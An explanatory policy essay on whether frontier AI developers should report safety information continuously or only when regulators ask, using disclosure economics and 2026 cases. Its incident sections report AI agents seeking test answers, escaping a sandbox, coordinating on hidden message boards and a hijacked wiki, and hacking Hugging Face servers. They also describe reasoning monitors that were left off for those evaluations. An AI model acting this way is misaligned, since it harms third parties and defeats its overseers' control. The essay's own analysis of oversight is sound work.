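# Should frontier AI developers report safety information continuously or only when regulators ask?

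## Safety information and two ways for governments to get it

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Such a company knows more about the dangers of its models than any government does. Safety information is what the company knows about these dangers, from test results to records of accidents. A government has two basic ways to get it. Push reporting is a standing legal duty to send or publish information before anyone asks. A pull request is an authority's demand for particular information, at a time the authority chooses.

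A government can use both continuous reporting and requests to get safety information. The dispute is over what developers should report without being asked, how often they should report it, and what can wait until an official has a reason to ask. It became much more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

The term "frontier" has no precise boundary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can run many applications. Statutes set their own thresholds. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.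 The European Union's AI Act has a category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Fixed numerical thresholds can become outdated. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, more efficient training will in all likelihood soon produce models that fall below California's threshold but outperform today's best.

### What developers know and governments do not

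OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives examples of three kinds of safety information that a developer holds. The first is test results, which show what a model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI knew that there were 198 tasks, out of 898 in a test of skill at breaking into software called ExploitGym, that none of its models had solved before July 2026. The second is risk assessments, which turn such results into a judgement, such as OpenAI's view that its Astra models may have "cyber-critical capabilities". The third is information about where safeguards are running. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it ran them on most of its staff's work with coding agents but not on certain cybersecurity evaluations.

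Safety information also includes facts about internal deployment, which is the developer's own use of a model, including one it has not released and may never release. It also includes reports of incidents and near misses. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice version of a US government form, but the practice version failed to load, and over several months the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the live State Department website. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes one in which AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) tampered with software that other jobs inside the company could have picked up and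 run. The investigators found no evidence that any job did.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". Many events that an engineer would call incidents fit neither category.

Governments lack this information mainly because so much of it arises inside companies. Customers, journalists and academics can examine a product on the market, but evidence of how a model behaves in a company's own test environment stays on the company's servers. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get. If the best internal models pull further ahead of the public ones, the gap between what developers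 and governments know will grow too.

Companies have been slow to volunteer this information. Bommasani and colleagues found no settled norms of transparency in the industry and "systemic opacity" in key areas. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* raised the question of how often this had happened at companies that chose not to disclose it, which nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that by late August Meta had also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Meta's silence in July therefore had not meant that it had no incidents to disclose.

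Regulators' capacity is a separate problem. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, could not investigate or fine those models' providers until 2 August 2026. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller.

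Sometimes the developer does not know about an incident either. In 2026 OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered this, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office. In late July an outside testing firm, Irregular, had to tell OpenAI that its models had reached the public internet during a misconfigured test, as OpenAI later acknowledged. A company cannot report what it does not know, so LawAI wants any wider duty to report to come with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

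### Who starts the exchange

Governments can get safety information through push, where developers report it without being asked, or pull, where an authority asks for it. SB 53's incident-reporting rule is an example of push. A developer must notify California's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not the office has asked. California's attorney general used pull in autumn 2026, when he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena for details of its models' security and risks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

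Voluntary disclosure differs from both methods because the company starts the exchange, has no duty to report, and can stop when it likes. Governments can encourage both volunteers and reluctant reporters with a safe harbour, which promises reduced penalties for those who report promptly and truthfully. LawAI cites aviation as the precedent.

People confuse four other choices with this one, and many complaints about "push" or "pull" are actually about one of those four.

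Reporting rules differ in what triggers a report. A periodic report is due on a fixed schedule, like the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk assessments that large frontier developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. An event-triggered report is due after something happens, such as an incident or the release of a new model. Event triggers need a rule for when the deadline starts running, and that rule can matter more than the number of days allowed. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. That is fairly quick if counted from detection, but the police counted from July and complained of a delay of about two months.

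"Continuous reporting" can mean, strictly, an unbroken flow of data from the company to somebody else or, loosely, periodic reports plus a duty to update promptly when something material changes. Something close to the strict kind exists inside companies. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has required automated monitoring of every training run and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools, with alerts that page its own researchers and security engineers. LawAI's proposal for California, which combines quarterly risk reports with incident reports, is continuous only in the loose sense.

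Who receives the information is also a separate choice. It can go to the public, to a regulator in confidence, or to an independent reviewer. Reports that developers send without being asked need not be public. California's incident reports, for example, go to the state, which may share them with the legislature and certain agencies, while the public gets aggregated information once a year.

Someone must also decide what a report contains. In November 2025 the European Commission issued a form with set fields for reporting serious incidents (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). SB 53 specifies much less. As LawAI reads it, a developer must say when the incident happened, why it is reportable and whether the company's own use of a model was involved, and the account of events need only be "short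 and plain". Developers in effect set the content of the quarterly summaries, since they summarise whatever assessments they chose to carry out. With a pull request, the authority chooses the content, which helps only if it knows what to ask for.

Verification is a check of a report by someone other than the company that wrote it. Neither continuous reporting (push) nor reporting on request (pull) provides this check. A company can give inaccurate information in a routine filing or in response to a subpoena. Even an accurate report may be ritual disclosure, which satisfies the rule without changing what the company or the report's readers do.

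### Cases that strain the definitions

Some rules oblige a company to keep records and produce them on demand. These rules are a form of pull because the company sends nothing until somebody asks, even though its duty to keep records is continuous. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents. Tracking and documenting create a record, but only reporting sends information. OpenAI's web form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, adds a pull mechanism to record-keeping by letting people request the model documentation that the Act requires. Record-keeping still matters a great deal, since an authority cannot obtain what a company never wrote down or has already deleted. After the Hugging Face breach, several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, which gave them no information but protected whatever they might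 demand later.

Road safety offers an odder case. *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance to report certain crashes. Its legal form suggests pull. NHTSA issued it under investigative powers that let the agency order a company to answer questions. The order binds only the companies "named in and served with" it, as NHTSA puts it in a 2026 notice, and NHTSA numbers its demands as "Requests".

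In practice, the order works as a push system, because companies must report crashes whether or not any official has heard of them. They must report some crashes within five calendar days of receiving notice, and other crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems monthly. NHTSA calls these crashes a primary source of information on potential defects. The third amended version of the order has been in force since June 2025, and the agency has sought approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years.

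Under the sleeping-authority test, the order is a standing duty, because NHTSA asked once and the reports have kept coming. The agency's existing powers to request information were strong enough to create this duty without a new statute, and it can revise the duty as it learns. The reports still need separate verification. Companies have reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the data.

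Live access to a system is harder to classify as either continuous reporting or reporting on request. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its model GPT-5.5, which a Commission spokesperson said would let the Commission monitor the model's deployment, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Anthropic had not agreed to give the same access to its Mythos model. The Commission responded that it would make sure to get access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Just before those powers took effect, Borak (2026) noted in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that they include access to models as an investigative step.

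Standing access to a model seems continuous, but if the regulator receives nothing until an official looks, each look is a form of pull, a small request that the company has agreed to in advance. A feed that automatically sent alerts to the regulator would be push, and continuous in the strict sense. Access to a model lets an authority run its own tests and produce valuable new information, but it doesn't open the company's files. Access to GPT-5.5 would have revealed nothing about what a different, unreleased model was doing on OpenAI's servers that summer.

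A report from an employee to an authority fits neither definition, because the company sends nothing. It can include information that the company chose not to send and the authority did not think to request. Bommasani and colleagues count whistleblower protection among the key instruments for greater transparency, and since 2 August 2026 EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. Staff who share information still face risks. Duball, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three had been the company's contact for the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. Because the alleged sharing was with evaluators and not a government, the case does not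 test the legal protection for whistleblowers, but colleagues considering a report to a regulator will have noticed the firings.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym internally to measure how well its models could hack. For an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that stop customers from using the models for attacks, and it had confined the models to a test environment without open access to the internet. Agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, when the incident was already under way.

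The agents were looking for the answers to the test. They got around their confinement, exchanged findings on an improvised message board, and by 11 July were running code on Hugging Face's servers. According to Axios, which drew on OpenAI's technical report, the breach extended to 41 production servers and four private code repositories, which the agents downloaded. An independent review found that roughly 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 used the message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

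In late May, during training, an internal OpenAI team had already seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity took down an internal service. The leaders who handled that failure did not know about the message board, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed after repairs. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of its monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

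Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own detection system. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described what had happened and said that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity. The next day they compared evidence with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) said so publicly on 21 July.

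Governments learned of the breach in several ways. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites a Commission official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had incidents of its own, had each informed the Commission bilaterally before the news became public. For OpenAI's role in this breach, that leaves a window of about a day. Rozen reports that the US president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing by 23 July, but does not say who gave it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. It is doubtful that any law required these notices, since the incident may not have met the legal thresholds for reporting. Subpoenas followed from Alabama in late August and later from California.

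OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the incident. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings of May and June.

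It is hard to say which reporting rule would have caught this. If an official had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models had attacked Hugging Face, the company could honestly have answered that it knew of no such attack, and a duty to report the breach on discovery would not yet have applied. But there had been early signs inside the company since May. A request from an official would have uncovered them only if the official had some reason to ask about odd agent behaviour during training. A periodic report on internal deployment might have included them if its writers had talked to the right team, which the people managing the July outage apparently had not done.

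In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still could not know about the breach, including whether OpenAI had observed anything similar beforehand. OpenAI had, and the public learned this on 26 August because the company chose to publish it. The Centre for European Policy's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* makes the same point about the breach as a whole, which the public knows about only because OpenAI and Hugging Face were willing to talk.

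## Why a developer would test, report or stay silent

Economists have a reason to expect even companies without good will to disclose the dangers of their products unasked. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with boxes of apples. A buyer knows that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie. If he keeps quiet, the buyer should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. The seller therefore does best to give the exact number, whatever it is.

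When there are many sellers, those with the best products speak up first. Buyers then think worse of everyone still silent, which gives the best of the silent sellers a reason to speak up too. Economists call this unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a "persuasion game", in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. One of its examples is a regulated firm facing a regulator. The firm can withhold facts but cannot falsify them, and it ends up withholding nothing because the regulator assumes that anything missing is bad.

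If frontier AI worked like this, governments would need only a law against lying, and could do without continuous reporting or requests for information. If a developer published no results on whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, customers would assume the worst, as they would about an unlabelled box, and any rival with a better result would publish it.

### Where the unravelling argument breaks down

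The argument applies only to claims that an outsider can check easily. In Grossman's account, a statement of a diamond's weight qualifies, but a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world does not. A developer's statement that its model solved a certain number of tasks in a named test is fairly easy to check, though an outsider would need access to the model to repeat the test. A statement that the company's safeguards are adequate is closer to the doctor's boast.

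What a developer reports may also depend on how much readers can absorb. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller then reports the most favourable items and leaves out the rest. The buyer knows this and allows for it, but still never sees the bad results. Even a sceptical reader could be in much the same position if a developer ran 200 evaluations and published 20.

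In Grossman's model, buyers pay less when a seller stays silent about quality, because they would bear the loss if the product were bad. But many of the people an AI model might harm are not its customers. A software company that gets good code from a model has little reason to pay less for it, even if the model might attack someone else's servers.

The premise that fails most clearly is that the audience knows the company has something to tell. In Grossman's example, the buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom admits that his result holds only if the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One explanation it gives is that investors cannot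 tell whether a manager has any news. Silence might mean bad news or no news, so investors cannot assume that every silent company is the worst possible one.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies this to safety testing. Some firms have tested their products and others have not, and consumers cannot tell which. Firms with bad results therefore keep quiet, and consumers mistake them for firms that never tested.

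A simplified version of their model, with the share of firms that test held fixed, shows roughly how many can hide their results. Suppose products range evenly from a harm of 0 to a harm of 100 and half the firms have tested theirs. Firms that found a harm below about 59 disclose it, and the other 41% of testers stay silent. Consumers assume that any silent firm's product has a harm of 59, which is the correct average for silent firms. The average is that low because most silent firms never tested, and the untested products have an average harm of 50. If 90% of firms have tested, only 24% of testers can hide their results. If all have tested, only a firm with the worst possible product can.

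Frontier AI is far from that last case. When Meta was silent in July 2026 about models escaping from tests, outsiders could not tell whether it had found nothing, had not looked, or had found something and kept it to itself.

An untested firm would like to prove that it is hiding nothing, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that it cannot, because no private auditor could certify its ignorance. They point out that a state has better tools, such as testimony under oath and subpoenas backed by criminal penalties. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that a single question can turn a seller's right to keep bad news private into a duty to disclose it. This happens when the buyer asks, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the seller must answer truthfully. A pull request puts a developer in the same position, but only if an official thinks to send one.

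### Why an authority would check only some cases

Officials cannot ask about everything, and checking the answers is expensive. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out what two parties should do when only one of them can see the facts and must pay for an audit to prove them to the other. In his model, one party has an uncertain income and owes the other a payment. They agree in advance how much will be paid and when an audit will take place.

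The best agreement with a fixed rule for audits looks like an ordinary bond. The debtor pays a set amount, and nobody examines the books unless income falls below some threshold. Then there is an audit, and the payment depends on what it finds. The parties therefore spend money on verification only when income is low and the facts affect what should happen next. Townsend also shows that random audits can leave both sides better off than a fixed rule.

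The case for asking selectively is economic. The European AI Office, with 38 people working on AI safety, could not repeat every evaluation that every developer runs, and would learn little from repeating most of them. It does better to focus on the models and events that worry it, with some random checks so that no company can count on not being checked.

However, developers have less reason to come forward than the party with the private information in Townsend's model. That party starts the audit by declaring that it cannot pay, and does so willingly because its payment falls by more than the audit costs. A developer that declares a bad test result can usually expect no such relief, and may face an investigation and a delayed launch. An authority that waits for developers to declare trouble therefore has to make hiding it worse for them than declaring it. An authority that chooses when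 to ask avoids this problem, but has to find signs of trouble itself.

### Reporting oneself for a smaller penalty

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, explain how a reduced fine can encourage offenders to report themselves. If inspectors catch 40% of offenders and fine each of them 100, an offender who stays silent expects to pay 0.4 × 100 = 40. If the authority instead offers a guaranteed fine of 40, or slightly less, to anyone who confesses, offenders come forward. The law deters offences as well as before, because offenders still expect to pay about 40.

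Self-reporting saves the authority inspections because it no longer has to inspect firms that have confessed. An authority that inspects 40% of 1,000 firms would carry out 400 inspections. If 200 of those firms have offended and all of them report themselves, it would inspect 40% of the remaining 800, or 320. This saving would be small in AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

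Two other gains that Kaplow and Shavell mention seem more important here. First, when an authority knows that harm has occurred but not who caused it, a confession makes the search unnecessary. In July 2026, Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder but not whose model it was. Second, an early report of a toxic spill gives people time to limit the damage, and the same should be true of an AI agent that is still running on someone else's servers.

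The arithmetic also gives the size of the discount needed. With a 40% chance of getting caught and a fine of 100, the penalty for confessing has to fall by 60. If investigators already have enough evidence to make the chance 90%, a reduction of 10 is enough. A safe harbour would be too generous to a company that confessed after the subpoena arrived if it gave that company the same discount as one that confessed before anyone suspected it.

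These incentives to report work only if a developer that stays silent might be caught. If there is no chance of that, even a small penalty for reporting a problem gives the developer a reason to hide it. Continuous reporting therefore relies on inspections, regulators' requests and whistleblowers to give developers a reason to comply.

Kaplow and Shavell also suggest why so many offenders fail to report in practice. The discount for reporting is often too small given the odds of detection, and some offenders underestimate those odds or know that their own are low. Others do not realise they have done anything reportable, like a firm that does not know a chemical it uses is regulated as toxic. Handling reports also costs the authority money. With a 40% chance of inspection, self-reporting saves it money only if an inspection costs more than one and a half times as much as processing a confession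 and collecting the penalty, so it may be best not to require reports of minor harms.

### The incentive not to look

The offenders in Kaplow and Shavell's main model know what they have done. A developer, by contrast, often has to run a test to find out whether its AI system is dangerous. A duty to report what it knows makes skipping the test more attractive.

Polinsky and Shavell consider a firm that can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Mandatory disclosure removes that choice, so the test is worth less to the firm. A firm that skips the test is also better off under mandatory disclosure, because consumers take its silence to mean that it has no results rather than suspecting it of hiding bad ones. Fewer firms therefore test, and if the effect is strong enough, the duty to disclose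 defeats its own purpose because firms have little to disclose.

The price of a test is only part of why a developer might not run it. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) studies sellers who can test for free. If these sellers are reluctant to test, the reason must be what they would have to do with the results.

The same literature does not conclude that disclosure duties are a mistake. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) is more favourable to duties. In its model, voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information, because they can profit from good news and hide the rest, and mandatory disclosure by sellers is socially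 desirable.

Shavell assumes, though, that sellers know no more than buyers before they investigate. Bar-Gill and Porat show how the incentives change when sellers already know more. Their example is a homeowner who suspects, after ten years in the house, that underground water may be damaging the foundations. She could hire a surveyor, but if she would have to show buyers the report, she may prefer not to know and to sell at the price of a house whose owner never had a reason to hire one. A frontier developer is in a similar position, because its staff have watched a model throughout its training and may have suspicions long before any formal test. If it would have to disclose the results, a developer with serious suspicions may be less willing to test than one with none, even though its model needs testing more.

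Mandatory disclosure still ranks first in Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model. One change that can reverse this ranking is letting the seller make improvements or repairs before the sale. That matters for AI, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw can often do something about it without telling anyone. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms can't make such repairs, and test results only guide prices and purchases. If a reporting duty discourages a developer from testing, the government loses both the report and any repair the developer might have made on its own.

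California's SB 53 allows this kind of avoidance because its quarterly summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make.

The obvious reply is to require developers to test as well as report. Polinsky and Shavell accept this in principle, saying that a duty to disclose would do no harm if a government could perfectly regulate what firms find out. LawAI notes that the EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave (adversarial testing).

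Requiring tests is difficult because a regulator has to know which ones to require. Polinsky and Shavell observe that US rules make bicycle makers test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and don't make them test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. Regulators have had decades to think about bicycles and mattresses, but very little time to think about AI agents that leave messages for one another on a wiki.

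### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a developer can run a test that costs 1 and has a 20% chance of finding a serious problem. Finding the problem is worth 20 to the developer because it can then fix the model before the model fails in use. If the government learns of the problem, delays and restrictions cost the developer 30. If the developer conceals the problem, the authority has a 40% chance of catching the concealment and fining the developer 100.

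Once the developer has found a problem, it will report it if the law requires it to, because reporting costs 30 and hiding costs 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average. Since reporting costs less than hiding, Kaplow and Shavell's condition is met, and the system works by their standard.

Push reporting discourages the developer from testing in the first place, because it knows that any problem it finds will reach the government. Its expected gain from testing is 0.2 × (20 − 30) − 1 = −3, and its gain from not testing is zero, so it does not test. It then has nothing to report and has broken no rule.

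Under pull, suppose there is a 10% chance that an official asks. The developer then loses an average of 0.1 × 30 = 3 per problem in dealings with the government. Testing still gains it 0.2 × (20 − 3) − 1 = 2.4, so it tests. The government learns of a problem only if one exists and an official asks, which happens 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time. With no duty and no requests, the developer would also test, for a gain of 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3, but the government would learn nothing.

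If the law requires both the test and the report, the developer loses 3 but cannot lawfully refuse, and the government learns of a problem 20% of the time.

| Rule | Developer's gain from testing | Does it test? | Chance that the government learns of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, no requests | 3 | Yes | 0% |
| Push | −3 | No | 0% |
| Pull, 10% chance of a request | 2.4 | Yes | 2% |
| Push with a required test | −3 | Yes, by law | 20% |

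Pull's advantage over push here is larger than the last column shows. Under push alone nobody finds the problem, while under pull the developer finds it 20% of the time and has its own reasons to fix it, whether or not an official hears of it.

Asking more often helps only up to a point. The developer keeps testing as long as the chance of a request is below 50%, so the most that pull can deliver is just under 10%. If the chance of a request rises above 50%, the developer stops testing and the government again learns nothing. Better targeting does not raise this limit, because the developer's decision to test depends on the chance of a request when it has a problem, and better targeting increases that chance. Targeting does spare officials from sending requests to companies with nothing to report.

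The result for push depends heavily on the assumption that the developer loses 30 when the government finds out about a problem. If that loss were below 15, the developer would test under push without being required to, and the government would learn of a problem 20% of the time. A developer will report what it already knows if the penalty is no more than 40, but it will choose to test only if the penalty is much lower. A safe harbour designed only to encourage reporting could therefore produce honest reports but very few tests.

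Raising the value of the test has the same effect as lowering the penalty. Under push alone, the developer would test if finding a problem were worth more than 35 to it, which could happen if courts made it pay for harm that a test would have prevented. The example gives no reward for a clean result. Because the developer gets a clean result 80% of the time, a reward of more than 3.75 from customers or insurers would also lead it to test under push. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, clean results raise demand, so some firms keep testing even when they must disclose everything.

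If enforcement is weak and the authority catches only 10% of concealed problems, the expected penalty for hiding one is 10, and the developer resumes testing because it plans to hide any problems it finds. A regulator that saw many tests and few reports might conclude that the models were safe.

The required test also has to be thorough. If a developer can satisfy the rule with a test that costs a tenth as much and is a tenth as likely to find anything, it will lose 0.3 instead of 3, and the government's chance of learning about a problem will drop from 20% to 2%, no better than under pull. The authority must also punish developers that skip the test. If it catches 40% of them, the fine has to be more than 7.5.

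The example fits some kinds of information better than others. Developers will measure what their models can do whatever the reporting rules are, because they need the results to build and sell the models. OpenAI's hacking test of July 2026 was one such measurement. Developers probably have a stronger incentive to avoid tests with less commercial value, such as searching for ways a model used only inside the company might evade its monitors.

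A company can learn of an incident without running a test, but someone still has to decide how far to investigate it. OpenAI's on-call staff made such a decision when they let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. Nothing suggests that a reporting duty affected that decision. But under a law that covered only what the company had established, investigating further could have given OpenAI something to report, while closing the alert would not have.

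## Information requests and subpoenas

An official with the right powers could have asked OpenAI why its staff let the cybersecurity evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, but none did, because nobody outside the company knew about the alert. By the end of October, after the breach had become public, the European Commission, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the attorneys general of Alabama and California had demanded information from OpenAI. The European Commission and the FTC had also questioned Anthropic.

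### How a pull power works

A company can ignore an official's questions unless a law requires it to answer. In the EU, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that a provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep, and any further information the Commission needs to judge whether the provider is obeying the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false answer.

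If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks on a European scale, for instance after an alert from its independent scientific advisers. The provider must then give access through its programming interface or other technical means, which can include source code. The office can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

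Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The fixed sum therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A provider risks a fine if it ignores a request, refuses access to a model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether on purpose or through negligence. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Officials must protect any trade secrets they see during the process.

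One American demand is public in full. In *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office used the state's law against deceptive trade practices to order OpenAI on 20 August to answer 16 requests by 10 a.m. on 14 September. OpenAI had to name every employee involved in the breach or in the testing that led to it, and everyone who had ever raised a concern about the safety of its model testing. It had to list each document it withheld as legally privileged and give the reason. If a relevant document no longer existed, it had to say who destroyed it, when and why. Someone at the company had to swear that the answers were complete and "in no way misleading".

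The subpoena also requires OpenAI to send any relevant material it finds after it has responded. This gives OpenAI a small ongoing duty to report, much as NHTSA's single order on crashes led to years of reports.

American authorities usually cannot punish a company on their own for refusing to provide information. The FTC's main tool is the civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that needs no judge's approval. The recipient can petition the agency to narrow or withdraw it. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and penalties follow only if the company defies the court. Judges rarely find that an agency had no right to ask. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or just to check that a company is obeying the law. A company is therefore more likely to narrow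 or delay a demand than to defeat it.

### The European Commission's first requests

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026, and it used them to send its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the AI Office, describes its approach until then as very cooperative.

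The Commission has confirmed the requests but does not seem to have published them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not say who had received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. TIC's en la Web, a Spanish technology site, puts the number of recipients at more than 30 (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Sending requests to that many companies, most of which had no known incident, is closer to a survey than an investigation.

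Later questions were narrower. In October Virkkunen spoke of requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent them after it found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. In November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

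Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One difficulty is that the Act regulates companies that put models on the European market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The Commission has expressed no such doubt in public. In September its spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

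### The American demands

No federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour they find in testing, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* American officials have therefore relied on older consumer protection laws.

Alabama's attorney general was investigating whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" had broken such a law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had additional leverage because OpenAI signed a binding agreement when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*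 (2026)). Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. It covers incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, not only the Hugging Face breach, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

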